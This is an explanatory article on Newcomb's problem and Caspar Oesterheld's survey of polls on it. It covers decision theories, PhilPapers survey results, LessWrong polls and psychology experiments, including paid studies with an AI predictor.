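# Caspar Oesterheld's survey of polls on Newcomb's problem

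## What is Newcomb's problem, and what did Oesterheld's post do?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment about rational choice. A person faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and keeps the contents of whatever they take. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left that box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The person knows all of this, and nobody can change the contents now.

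Philosophers have argued about the right choice since 1969, and Neal (2026) writes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that they still have not reached a consensus. In June 2017, the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld published a blog post collecting the polls he could find on which choice people say they would make.

The physicist William Newcomb, of the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, devised the problem, and the Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick first published it. In Nozick's version, the chooser has enormous confidence in the predictor's powers, but Nozick doesn't make it infallible. Schmidtz and Wright (2008) point out in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* that both boxes are opaque in this version. The chooser still knows what the first box contains, so making it transparent, as later versions do, doesn't change the problem's structure. Nozick also closed a loophole by specifying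 that the predictor puts nothing in the second box if it foresees that the chooser will leave the decision to chance, such as by flipping a coin.

### Four payoffs and two arguments

Since the predictor can err, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

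The case for two-boxing is a dominance argument, meaning that one option is better in every possible state of the world. If the million is in the box, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it isn't, taking both yields $1,000 instead of nothing.

The case for one-boxing starts from the predictor's record. People who take both boxes nearly always find the opaque one empty and leave with $1,000, while people who take one nearly always leave with a million. To make this exact, let p be the probability that the predictor is right, and suppose it is the same for both kinds of chooser. A one-boxer can expect p × $1,000,000. A two-boxer gets $1,000 for certain, plus the million in the cases where the predictor slipped, which comes to $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000. The two are equal when

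p × 1,000,000 = 1,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000,000

2,000,000 × p = 1,001,000

p = 0.5005

Above that value, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff, so the argument holds even if the predictor is only slightly better than a coin toss. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, the expected payoff is $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. The threshold depends on the ratio between the prizes. Neal notes that if the large prize were only ten times the small one, the predictor would have to be right more than 55% of the time.

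People may not choose according to this arithmetic. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time, although the expected payoffs are then $600,000 for one box and $401,000 for two. Neal disagrees and thinks many people would still take one. Neither offers data, but their disagreement matters for polls because when a question calls the predictor "reliable" without giving a number, each respondent has to assume one.

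The two arguments use the same four payoffs but group them differently. Schmidtz and Wright show this by redrawing the table with the columns "predictor is correct" and "predictor is mistaken". One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 or $0, two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, and neither choice is better in both columns. The chooser now has to consider how likely the predictor is to be correct, and if the predictor is good, this favours one-boxing.

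Dominance reasoning fails when the act changes the odds of the states. A student makes this mistake by reasoning that an evening at the cinema beats an evening of revision whether they pass or fail. Many of the readers who wrote to *Scientific American* about the problem in 1973 thought two-boxers were making the same mistake. Martin Gardner, the magazine's columnist, gave Nozick space to answer them in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), and Nozick replied with a story about a disease.

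A man knows that his father is either S or T. S died young of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also makes people inclined towards scholarly life. T did not have the gene. The man would somewhat rather be an academic than a baseball player, but choosing academia would be evidence that S is his father and that he will die young, so he chooses baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The man's choice is evidence about who his father is but has no influence on it, and Nozick held that only influence should count against dominance. If the contents of the opaque box are as settled as the man's parentage, the player in Newcomb's problem should likewise follow dominance and take both boxes.

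Nozick did not think the story settled the question. He thought anyone who argues from a clear case to a hard one must also explain why the hard case feels harder, since whatever makes it harder might also change the answer. He asked the same of the one-boxers, some of whom had written that the problem was no different from one in which the chooser moves first and openly.

### Three decision theories

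Philosophers have built the two arguments into general theories of choice, and a third theory came later.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an act should be judged by what it causes. Taking one box cannot cause the million to be there, because the predictor has already acted. Let q be the chooser's probability, before choosing, that the box is full. One-boxing is then worth q × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is. CDT therefore recommends two-boxing, however accurate the predictor is.

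On evidential decision theory (EDT), an act should be judged by how good the outcome is expected to be given that one does it. With an accurate predictor, taking one box is strong evidence that the box is full. EDT recommends one-boxing for any accuracy above 0.5005.

Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT) in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety. Under FDT, one should choose as if setting the output of one's decision procedure wherever it is run or predicted. They compare this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which we expect to give the same answer to the same sum even though neither affects the other. A good predictor has an accurate model of the chooser, so the model will almost certainly have reached the same conclusion as the chooser.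 The choice is therefore between one-boxing with a box that is very probably full and two-boxing with a box that is very probably empty, and FDT recommends one-boxing.

FDT and EDT disagree in cases like Nozick's disease. Yudkowsky and Soares use a standard example, the smoking lesion, which imagines that smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. EDT in its usual form recommends giving up smoking, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. CDT and FDT both recommend smoking, and FDT does so because the lesion doesn't contain a model of anyone's reasoning.

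A person's answer to Newcomb's problem therefore does not reliably show which decision theory they follow. One-boxers may be following EDT, FDT or no theory. Yudkowsky and Soares mention refined versions of EDT that recommend taking both boxes. Neal defends CDT and two-boxing for any predictor that could be built today, but argues that CDT recommends taking one box if the predictor fully simulates the chooser's thoughts. The chooser could not then tell whether they were the real person or the simulation, and the simulation's choice causally determines whether the box is filled.

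### Nozick's claim about how people divide

Nozick's 1969 essay contains an informal poll. He had put the problem to many friends and students, and Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) quotes his report that nearly all of them found the answer obvious. But they seemed "to divide almost evenly on the problem", and many on each side thought the other side was "just being silly".

He gave no numbers, and a philosopher's friends and students are not a representative sample. In an endnote, he invited readers to try the problem on their acquaintances and suggested that psychologists might investigate whether people's answers correlated with some other trait.

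Nozick's remark combines two claims, that people divide evenly on the problem and that each of them finds the answer obvious. A poll can test the first by counting answers, but it can test the second only if it also asks people how sure they are. The evidence on the first claim was mixed. Of the first 148 letters to *Scientific American*, Gardner's column reported 89 for one box and 37 for two, which is far from even, though the letter writers were self-selected. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem* compares Nozick's remark with David Bourget and David Chalmers's much later survey of professional philosophers and finds a similar divide there.

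Before Oesterheld's post, a piece on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, had also raised the possibility that different groups divide differently. In *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, the author leaned towards one-boxing, saw that most philosophers did not, and wondered whether that was a reason to reconsider.

### The 2017 post

Oesterheld published "A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem" on 27 June 2017 on his personal blog, *The Universe from an Intentional Stance*. Five days earlier, in *A comprehensive list of decision theories*, Oesterheld (2017) had tried to catalogue every rival to CDT and EDT, including obscure and unpublished ones. In May he had asked on LessWrong whether causal decision theorists were trying to outsmart conditional probabilities, and had invited comments there on a draft about cooperation that relied on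 alternatives to CDT. He therefore had a stake in the theoretical dispute, although a list of other people's polls leaves less room for such leanings than an argument would.

At the time, Oesterheld worked at the Foundational Research Institute, a group that studied how to prevent suffering on a very large scale. He later earned a doctorate in computer science at Carnegie Mellon, where he was also assistant director of the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab. He is now at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, according to *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*, his mentor profile at the research training programme MATS. He works there on improving how AI models reason about questions whose answers nobody can check, such as those in decision theory.

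On 20 September 2017, Oesterheld posted a link to *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem* on LessWrong. One of the eight comments there is a reader's summary of the post's method and findings. The reader credits the search to Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein, a colleague at the institute. They included every poll and survey they could find that recorded people's preferred choice.

According to that reader, the list covers polls of professional philosophers, including decision theorists, polls of other populations, and two of LessWrong's annual reader surveys. The main finding fits the conventional wisdom. Philosophers, and decision theorists especially, tend to give a "substantial but not overwhelming majority in favour of two-boxing". Other groups mostly split more evenly, with a lean towards one-boxing. The LessWrong surveys show a very large majority for one-boxing, and a few other polls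 have similar results.

The reader disputed the phrase "closer to even", and thought the same figures showed the other groups favouring one-boxing about as strongly as the philosophers favoured two-boxing. The reader also noticed that the surveys with the most respondents came nearest to an even split. Chance could account for some of that, since results from small samples vary more. A random sample of 50 people from an evenly divided population will typically miss the true figure by about seven percentage points, against less than two for a sample of 1,000. But few of these polls are likely to be random samples, and a small poll often covers a single classroom or one blog's readership, so its result reflects that community's habits of thought.

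LessWrong is the clearest example. The summary's author could not tell whether the forum had shaped its readers' views on Newcomb's problem or attracted people who would one-box anyway. Both explanations seem likely to people in neither camp, and a one-off poll can't distinguish between them. Yudkowsky, one of the inventors of FDT, founded the site, and many of its readers will have seen the case for one-boxing there before answering any survey about it.

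The post collects existing polls and contains no new data. The polls differ greatly in size and quality, and their organisers recruited respondents in different ways and for different purposes. The post is most useful for finding out which groups have been polled and roughly how they answered. An average across all the polls would mean very little, because it would depend mostly on which communities happened to run one.

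Some of the other commenters doubted that the answers measured anything interesting. One argued that you should obviously take one box unless you think you can fool Omega, LessWrong's name for the predictor, so most polls only measure how many people think they can. Someone replied that academic decision theorists two-box more than most people, even though they understand that the problem rules out fooling the predictor. The philosopher James Joyce, a leading defender of CDT, grants that a causal decision theorist would want to become a one-boxer before meeting the predictor, a wish that would make no sense for someone who doubted the predictor's powers. Nozick had made a similar point in Gardner's column, where he said that convinced two-boxers expect to leave with only $1,000 and still think taking both boxes is best.

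But some of the magazine's correspondents were the other kind of two-boxer. They planned to settle on one box while the predictor was still watching, and hoped to change their minds at the last minute. Nozick commented that they gave the predictor too little credit. A poll that records only decisions would put their votes in the same category as Joyce's.

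## How do professional philosophers and decision theorists answer?

When Oesterheld compiled his list, the largest poll of professional philosophers was the PhilPapers Survey, which David Bourget and David Chalmers ran in November 2009 through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing. They ran a second survey in 2020, three years after Oesterheld's post. In both surveys, two-boxers outnumber one-boxers, and the margin is wider among decision theorists. The size of the lead depends on how one counts the many philosophers who chose neither answer.

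### The 2009 survey

For *What do philosophers believe?*, Bourget and Chalmers (2013) invited all 1,972 regular faculty at 99 leading departments to take a survey, and 931 (47.2%) completed it. Sixty-two of the departments were in the United States and 18 in the United Kingdom. All were strong in analytic philosophy, the dominant tradition in English-speaking universities, so the results are a much poorer guide to philosophers in other traditions. Men responded more often than women (48% against 37.7%), but correcting for gender and region changed each of the main answers by less than one percentage point.

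The survey had thirty questions, in a random order for each person. The full text of the Newcomb question was "Newcomb's problem: one box or two boxes?" It gave no payoffs and no figure for the predictor's accuracy, so respondents had to rely on whichever version they remembered. Bourget and Chalmers kept all their questions this short because longer descriptions would have required more arbitrary choices and introduced new ambiguities.

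The wording also leaves open whether the question is about which choice is rational or about what the respondent would do. The answers can differ. Suppose a philosopher thinks there is a 10% chance that one-boxing is rational. With a near-perfect predictor, taking one box gains about $999,000 if the one-boxers are right and loses $1,000 if they are wrong. Weighted by the philosopher's probabilities, that is $99,900 against $900, so they might take one box while believing that two-boxing is probably correct. If the large prize were only $2,000, the figures would be $100 against $900, which favours taking both boxes. Not everyone accepts that stakes can be added up across rival theories, but someone who does could honestly give either answer, depending on how they read the question.

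According to PhilPapers' *Preliminary Survey results*, 292 of the 931 respondents (31.4%) accepted or leaned toward two boxes, 198 (21.3%) accepted or leaned toward one, and 441 (47.4%) gave some other response. Respondents in this last group could accept both options, reject both, choose an intermediate view, call the question unclear, deny that there was a fact of the matter, say they were undecided or not familiar enough with the issue, or skip the question.

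### Counting the people who chose neither

Fewer than a third of philosophers in these figures are two-boxers, but most of the "other" responses did not express a rival view. About half came from the 23.5% of all respondents who said they were not familiar enough with the problem. Another 13.3% were undecided, 4.7% skipped the question and 2.0% found it too unclear to answer. Only one of the thirty questions, on the philosophy of time, had a larger "other" category.

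Leaving out all of these people leaves 490 who took a side, of whom 292 (59.6%) would take two boxes. So the same survey supports both "31% of philosophers would take two boxes" and "60% of philosophers with a view would take two boxes". The first figure better shows how widespread the view is in the profession, and the second how people divide once they have a view. The two-boxing majority reported in Oesterheld's post appears only in the second figure.

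Philosophers predicted this split well on average. Bourget and Chalmers also asked people to predict the results, and the 216 members of the target faculty who did so gave an average estimate of 60.0% for two-boxing, again leaving out "other" responses. Individual estimates missed the true figure by an average of 15.7 percentage points, but the overestimates and underestimates cancelled out.

Whether respondents accepted an answer or only leaned towards it is a rough measure of their confidence, so we can use it to test Nozick's remark that nearly everyone finds the answer obvious. Among the 2009 faculty, 20.5% accepted two-boxing and 10.8% leaned towards it, while 11.7% accepted one-boxing and 9.6% leaned that way. Only about half of those who took a side or were undecided accepted an answer. On the question of God's existence, about 85% of those who favoured atheism accepted it rather than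 leaning towards it. The philosophers of 2009 were therefore much less sure about Newcomb's problem than the friends and students Nozick described. However, Nozick may have been reporting first reactions, and the philosophers had had forty years of published argument to unsettle them.

The survey was open to anyone online, and 217 philosophy undergraduates took it. More than half (114) said they were not familiar enough with the problem. Forty chose one box and 35 chose two, a difference that could be due to chance. Two-boxers made up 47% of the students who chose, compared with 60% of the faculty. As with LessWrong's readers, a poll can't show whether studying philosophy makes people choose two boxes or whether two-boxers are more likely to stay in the subject. The undergraduates were also volunteers, whereas the faculty came from a fixed list, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

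### The 2020 survey

For the second survey, the organisers invited 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives 31.19% for one box and 39.03% for two. PhilPapers calculated these percentages from 1,071 respondents, leaving out the 714 who skipped the question or were not familiar enough with it. Of those who chose either one box or two, about 56% chose two.

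PhilPapers warns against comparing these percentages with those from 2009, which included people who skipped the question or didn't know the problem. In a direct comparison, one-boxing would appear to have risen by ten points and two-boxing by nearly eight. Adding the 714 excluded respondents back into the 2020 total gives 18.7% for one box and 23.4% for two, both below their 2009 levels.

That comparison is not fair either, because in 2020 the organisers surveyed philosophers well beyond the leading departments. In six English-speaking countries, they invited the regular faculty of every philosophy department that granted bachelor's degrees and had at least four members. Elsewhere, they invited philosophers who published in English, if their department had at least four such people. The 2020 form also made it easier to endorse more than one answer, though few people did so on this question.

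For a proper comparison with 2009, the organisers chose 100 departments by similar criteria and returned to the earlier way of counting answers. In these departments, 648 people completed the survey. One-boxing went from 21.3% to 20.1% and two-boxing from 31.4% to 31.2%. Among respondents who took a side, the two-boxing share rose by about one point, which is well within sampling error.

Among people who took part in both years, one-boxing fell from 23.1% to 21.7% and two-boxing from 35.0% to 33.5%, so the gap between them barely changed. Some people may have switched sides, but if so, the switches in each direction nearly cancelled out.

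In every row of the table below, the percentages for each answer are shares of everyone who completed the survey. The last column covers only those who favored one-boxing or two-boxing.

| Group | People | One box | Two boxes | Two-boxers among those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty at 99 leading departments, 2009 | 931 | 21.3% | 31.4% | 60% |
| Philosophy undergraduates, 2009 | 217 | 18.4% | 16.1% | 47% |
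| Comparable departments, 2020 | 648 | 20.1% | 31.2% | 61% |
| All respondents, 2020 | 1,785 | 18.7% | 23.4% | 56% |

The last two rows imply that philosophers outside the leading departments are split almost evenly. Subtracting the comparable departments from the full sample leaves roughly 200 one-boxers and 210 two-boxers. The 60–40 division may therefore be typical only of the highly ranked, mostly analytic departments that the 2009 survey covered.

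### Decision theorists

Thirty-one of the 2009 faculty listed decision theory as an area of specialisation. Thirteen of them accepted two-boxing and six leaned towards it, for a total of 19 (61%). Seven accepted one-boxing, and the other five either leaned towards it or gave some other response. At least 20 of the 31 accepted an answer outright, about twice the rate among the faculty as a whole.

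*2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a LessWrong post, breaks down the answers by field. Of 48 decision theorists, 21% chose one box and 73% chose two, a gap of 52 points, although the post's table lists it as 58. The results were almost the same for the 22 decision theorists in the comparable departments, at 23% and 73%.

No other field came close to this. Only specialists in ancient philosophy and in aesthetics favoured one-boxing. In several other fields, including applied ethics and the philosophy of cognitive science, two-boxing led by only four or five points. In the survey's official comparison, which excludes "other" responses, 23% of decision theorists chose one box, against 46% of everyone else. This is one of the larger gaps between specialists and non-specialists among the survey's hundred questions.

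The 2009 sample included only 31 decision theorists, so each counts for more than three percentage points. If they were a random sample of the field, the true share favouring two-boxing could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 76%. For the 48 in 2020, the range is about 59% to 83%. These ranges overlap so much that the apparent rise from 61% to 73% is no evidence that decision theorists have moved towards two-boxing. Some people probably answered both surveys, so the samples are not independent.

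Even in a sample as small as the 2020 one, a split of roughly 35 two-boxers to 10 one-boxers would be very unlikely if decision theorists were evenly divided. Their difference from other philosophers is also too large to attribute to chance. Both conclusions assume that the decision theorists who responded were typical of those who didn't. They also depend on a loose definition of a decision theorist. In 2009 respondents could list up to six specialisms, so the 31 decision theorists counted that year may include people who work mainly on something else.

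As with the students, neither survey can show whether decision theory turns people into two-boxers or attracts those who already are. The same uncertainty applies to philosophy of religion, the survey's most extreme case, where 78% of specialists who took a side were theists, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Few people would assume that studying the arguments caused the whole difference. Whether decision theorists' opinion should carry extra weight depends partly on which explanation is right.

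### Which other views go with each answer

In 2009, among respondents who took a side, theists tended to choose one box and atheists tended to choose two. The link was weak. Newcomb's problem does not appear in Bourget and Chalmers's list of the fifty strongest correlations between philosophical views, which goes down to 0.24 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

A weak correlation can still involve a visible difference between groups. In an example from the same paper, a correlation of 0.2 corresponds to 70% of one group holding a view and 52% of another. But Bourget and Chalmers caution that correlations between 0.1 and 0.2 are often considered too weak to reveal an underlying mechanism. They also had 2,023 pairs of answers to compare, so about twenty pairs would pass the usual 1% test of significance by chance.

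Bourget and Chalmers also looked for views that tend to occur together. One cluster combined two-boxing with support for classical logic and with invariantism, the view that the standard for knowing something does not shift with context. People in this cluster were slightly more likely to identify with David Lewis, a prominent defender of CDT. But the cluster changed with the statistical method, and Bourget and Chalmers could not say what it represented.

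In 2020, there were at least as many one-boxers as two-boxers in 17 groups of respondents who shared an answer to another question. Among people who favoured virtue ethics, which puts character at the centre of morality, 112 chose one box and 100 chose two. One-boxers also led by 84 to 67 among communitarians in political philosophy, 96 to 88 among people who thought wisdom was the most important aim of philosophy, and 33 to 22 among those who identified with the philosopher W. V. Quine.

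One-boxers made up 53% of the virtue ethicists who took a side, compared with 44% in the whole sample, so knowing that someone is a virtue ethicist is only weak evidence of how they would choose. Someone who cares about character more than single acts might take one box because they think it best to be the kind of person the predictor rewards. But these 17 groups stand out from a survey of a hundred questions, where some groups would lean towards one-boxing by luck. Specialising in decision theory has a correlation of only −0.13 with one-boxing, despite the large gap in the percentages, because decision theorists are such a small part of the sample.

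## How do other people answer, and how much does the wording matter?

Outside philosophy, most polls have found more one-boxers than two-boxers. One-boxers make up from just over half to nine tenths of those who take a side. Results from experiments vary even more. In one pair of studies, a few changes to the questionnaire turned a large majority for one box into a large majority for two.

### Readers of a magazine, a newspaper and a forum

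The earliest large sample is the mail that *Scientific American* received after Martin Gardner's column on the problem in July 1973. Of the first 148 correspondents who tried to resolve it, 126 chose one of the two options, and 71% of those chose one box. The other 22 rejected the question. According to Gardner's follow-up column, five suggested ways of cheating, 13 thought the conditions were impossible or inconsistent, and four thought that assuming such a predictor exists leads to a contradiction.

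*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* gives a larger count for the same magazine, in which 483 of 652 readers (74%) took one box and the rest took both. The follow-up column gives neither number and mentions only "more than 650 pages of letters". A full count of the letters should also include some people who refused to choose, since about one in seven of the first 148 writers did. The 652 may come from a later count that left them out. The two percentages are so close that it makes little difference which we use.

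The magazine had presented an argument for each side, so its readers were partly voting on which argument they preferred. But some had their own reasons. The novelist Isaac Asimov would have taken both boxes "without hesitation", expecting to lose the million, to show his support for free will. A tally groups him with the causal decision theorists, although his reason had nothing to do with theirs.

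In 2016 the Guardian polled its readers on the problem, again giving an argument for each side. Of the 31,854 votes, 53.5% were for one-boxing and 46.5% for two-boxing. With so many votes, chance is very unlikely to explain the seven-point gap, but the voters were self-selected.

LessWrong's readers agree with each other far more than professional philosophers do. In the forum's 2012 survey, 726 people chose one box and 78 chose two, so 90% of those who took a side were one-boxers. Another 53 were unsure, 86 did not understand the question and 240 left it blank. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* reports another poll of the forum, which asked how confident people were. Most respondents were at least 99% confident in one-boxing, and 77% were at least 80% confident. These readers fit Nozick's description of people who find the answer obvious much better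 than the professional philosophers do.

Oesterheld's list includes two of the annual LessWrong surveys. The LessWrong reader who summarised his post objected to its description of non-philosophers as "closer to even", and thought they leaned towards one box about as strongly as philosophers leaned towards two. In 2009, 60% of the philosophers who took a side chose two boxes, as did 70% of the decision theorists (19 of 27). Among the *Scientific American* correspondents, 71% chose one box, which supports the objection because they leaned about as strongly as the decision theorists did in the other direction. The Guardian's readers leaned less strongly than either group, which supports Oesterheld's description.

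Much of this disagreement is about how to weight the polls. The average share for one box is about 71% if the magazine, Guardian and 2012 LessWrong polls count equally, but it falls to 54% if every vote counts equally, because the Guardian poll had far more votes than the other two. Neither figure is an estimate of what the general public thinks, since all three polls reached people who already enjoyed puzzles or arguments about rationality.

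### The first experiments

Researchers who run an experiment can choose the wording and check that people have understood it. MacCrimmon and Larsson ran the first controlled study of Newcomb's problem in 1979, and 17 of their 19 participants took one box. With such a small sample, the true share in the population could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 97%. It was also unclear whether the participants understood that their choice had no influence on the prediction. Some may have assumed backwards causation, in which a later event causes an earlier one. If taking one box now could put the million there yesterday, every decision theory would recommend it.

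The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tried to remove this possibility in 1992 by replacing the mysterious predictor with a fictitious computer program, which supposedly predicted each participant's choice from an existing database. Of 40 participants, 26 (65%) still took only one box. The more mundane predictor may explain some of the fall from 89% to 65%, but samples of 19 and 40 are too small to be sure.

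Shafir and Tversky thought there was no good reason to take one box without backwards causation, so they concluded that the one-boxers were engaged in quasi-magical thinking, that is, acting as if they held a magical belief that they would not endorse if asked. In using this label, Shafir and Tversky assumed that two-boxing is correct. An evidential decision theorist would say that the 26 one-boxers were responding sensibly to good evidence about what was in the box, which requires no magical belief.

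A predictor's accuracy is also harder to describe than it looks. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whom Neal quotes, recalled that when he first met the problem he saw no puzzle in a predictor that was right 90% of the time. He assumed that almost everyone would take both boxes, so the predictor could be right about that often by forecasting two boxes for everybody. If 90 of every 100 people did take both boxes, this predictor would be right 90 times out of 100, yet all ten one-boxers would find their box empty. Knowing the overall success rate would then give nobody a reason to take one box. The usual argument for one-boxing depends on the predictor being good at identifying both one-boxers and two-boxers, and a question that gives a single percentage may leave this unclear.

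### Two studies with opposite results

The experiments in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* used a version of the problem without boxes. A game show host offers the participant $1,000, which they can take or refuse. Before the show, a machine predicted the participant's choice, and if it predicted a refusal, the organisers transferred $1 million to the participant's bank account. The machine has made two million predictions without a mistake. Refusing the $1,000 corresponds to one-boxing and taking it to two-boxing.

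The researchers recruited US residents for their first study through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Of the 99 people in the final sample, 84 (85%) refused the money. For the second study they used Prolific, a site that recruits research participants, and 31 of 92 (34%) refused. With samples of this size, a gap of 51 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance.

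The recruitment site was one of three differences the paper lists. The researchers also added a sentence to the Prolific participants' story, explaining that the machine based its prediction on information it collected about contestants before they arrived. They hoped this would discourage people from imagining that the machine could see the future. The comprehension questions differed too. The Mechanical Turk participants answered two, about what they would receive if the machine correctly predicted that they would refuse the money and if it correctly predicted that they would take it. The Prolific participants also had to work out what would happen if the machine was wrong.

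Because the three things changed together, the results can't show how much each contributed. To find out, the researchers would have had to vary them separately, for example by giving the extra sentence to half the people on each site, and the extra questions to half of those who got the sentence and half of those who didn't.

The researchers think the questions mattered most. Shafir and Tversky had also described an ordinary, information-based way of predicting and still found a majority for one box, so the researchers argue that the added sentence was probably not the main cause. This argument is reasonable but indirect, since the 1992 experiment differed from theirs in many other ways. They suggest that the two questions in the first study drew attention to the outcomes in which the machine was right, where refusing pays $1 million and accepting pays $1,000, and that the additional questions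 reminded people that the machine could be wrong, and so that the million was either in the account already or not.

If that is correct, neither questionnaire was neutral. Considering only the correct predictions amounts to rehearsing the case for one-boxing. Working out all four payoffs covers most of the dominance argument, because people can see that the $1,000 is a bonus whatever the machine predicted. The researchers regard the second study as the better test of what people think once they understand the problem. A one-boxer could reply that this study asked people to consider an error the machine had not made in two million attempts.

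Another difficulty is that the researchers excluded about 71% of the people they recruited on each platform (244 of 343 on Mechanical Turk and 228 of 320 on Prolific). These people had failed attention checks, not followed instructions or got a comprehension question wrong. Some of the comprehension questions were about an unrelated story about a pill, which the researchers included to test whether people care more about future experiences than past ones. It is sensible to leave out people who misread the problem, but the remaining three in ten may be unusually careful or patient.

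The studies also filtered participants differently. Prolific participants, unlike those on Mechanical Turk, had to answer correctly about the machine's mistakes to stay in the sample. The extra questions may therefore have changed some people's minds, or they may have removed people who would have refused the money.

Participants also answered a question that bears on why people take two boxes. They imagined waking after a night out with no memory of their decision, and said which choice they would rather learn they had made. A causal decision theorist such as Joyce would think it right to take the $1,000 but still hope to learn that they had refused it, since that would be a sign that they were now rich. Most two-boxers instead preferred to learn that they had taken the money (56 of 61 on Prolific and nine of 15 on Mechanical Turk).

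Most of these two-boxers therefore do not seem to have reasoned like philosophers who defend two-boxing. They may have doubted that the machine was as accurate as the story claimed. Some may also have used the question to stand by the decision they had just made.

### Paid experiments with an AI predictor

All the results so far involve imaginary money, but Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, paid people according to what they chose. Their participants, recruited through Prolific, saw a box with $1 in it and another with either $3 or nothing. The researchers told them that an AI system had already predicted their choice, and had put the $3 in the second box only if it predicted they would take that box alone. The researchers didn't say how accurate the AI was. It made no real predictions, and in the first study its "prediction" was always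 one-boxing.

Unlike the earlier experiments, these have a comparison group of participants who learned that a random wheel or generator had determined what was in the box. For them, taking one box is neither a cause nor a sign of finding $3, so no decision theory recommends it.

| Experiment | People | One-boxed with an AI predictor | One-boxed with a random device |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 200 | 41% | 26% |
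| December 2025 to January 2026, no prior contact | 601 in both versions | 45% | 15.3% |
| The same, after a chat with the AI or trial draws | | 42% | 15.3% |

The last column shows that between 15% and 26% of people gave up a dollar for nothing, although they had passed a comprehension check. Some may have been careless, and others may have liked the gamble. If a similar share of people do this in ordinary polls, the raw figures overstate how many people one-box because of the predictor. In the larger experiment, the AI raised one-boxing nearly 30 percentage points above this background level.

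Two-boxers were still in the majority in every condition. This may be due to the stakes as much as to the predictor. In the standard problem the large prize is a thousand times the small one, but here it is only three times as large. If p is the predictor's accuracy, a one-boxer's expected payoff is p × $3 and a two-boxer's is $1 + (1 − p) × $3. One-boxing therefore has the higher expected payoff only when p is above two thirds, compared with 0.5005 in the standard problem. We can't infer from these results what the same people would do with a million dollars in the box.

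In March 2026, Naito and Shirado gave another 303 people three everyday stories with the same structure. Participants' pay did not depend on their choices. In one story, a company has interviewed the participant and made a final decision about whether to offer them a job. It made the offer only if it predicted that they would not interview elsewhere. A second, equally attractive company now invites them to an interview. Across the three stories, 10.6% of people chose the equivalent of one box when nobody had predicted their choice, compared with 26.7% when an AI had predicted it and 36.6% when human experts had.

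In a final study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the AI's prediction after each. For half of them, the AI always predicted two-boxing, so anyone who took one box got nothing. One-boxing fell steadily in this group, but 30.6% still took one box in the fifth round, twice the share in the earlier groups with a random generator.

### Do one-boxers think they are changing the past?

Several of *Scientific American*'s correspondents thought that if anyone could set up Newcomb's problem, we might have to reconsider whether backwards causation is possible. Newcomb objected with a variant in which the predictor writes a whole number and leaves it in the opaque box. The chooser gets the million only if the number is prime, and the predictor writes a prime if it foresees one-boxing. It seems absurd that someone's choice could make a number prime. Nozick replied in Gardner's column that a believer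 in backwards causation can hold that the choice affects which number the predictor wrote without holding that it makes that number prime.

Probably few people hold such a view explicitly. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* proposes that people follow an unspoken rule of thumb of treating two things as causally connected whenever they go together very reliably. The rule works well in everyday life, and people would also apply it to a predictor with a perfect record, even if they were told plainly that the contents were fixed.

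The philosopher Dilip Ninan argued in 2014 that a slight suspicion that their choice determines what is in the box would be enough to make a causal decision theorist one-box. If they give this a probability of c, taking only that box gains them an expected c × $1,000,000 and loses them the $1,000, so they should one-box if c is above one in a thousand. On this explanation, a poll could find a large majority for one-boxing even among people who cared only about what their choice causes, as long as most of them slightly doubted the instructions.

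With prizes of $1 and $3, the same calculation requires a probability above one third. A slight doubt would therefore not explain why more than 40% of people took one box in the paid experiments. They would need to think there was a substantial chance that their choice influenced a decision the AI had already made, even though the researchers had told them it couldn't.

Evidential reasoning does not fit the results neatly either. After choosing, participants in the larger experiment estimated how often the AI would predict their choice correctly. The averages were 62% and 63%, just under the two thirds above which evidential reasoning favors one-boxing. Individual estimates varied, so some will have been above that threshold. But one-boxers and two-boxers gave similar estimates, which is surprising if they chose differently because they trusted the predictor to different degrees.

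Naito and Shirado suggest that one-boxers consider only the two outcomes, out of four, in which the prediction matches the choice, then compare $3 with $1 and take the single box. The game show researchers gave a similar explanation for their own results, in which asking about the other two outcomes may have turned a one-boxing majority into a two-boxing one. A person could simplify the problem this way without believing that causes run backwards and without working out what the evidence supports.

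People may also bring in habits from dealing with each other. A commenter on the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's website compares the predictor to someone who decides whether to trust us by judging our character. Such a person may offer us a large benefit and leave us free to take a little extra at their expense. People who reliably leave the extra will tend to receive more offers, so the habit benefits them over a lifetime even though they give something up each time. This might help explain why human experts had a stronger effect than the AI in the everyday stories, although some participants simply thought humans were more appropriate judges.

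## What can the polls tell us about the right decision theory?

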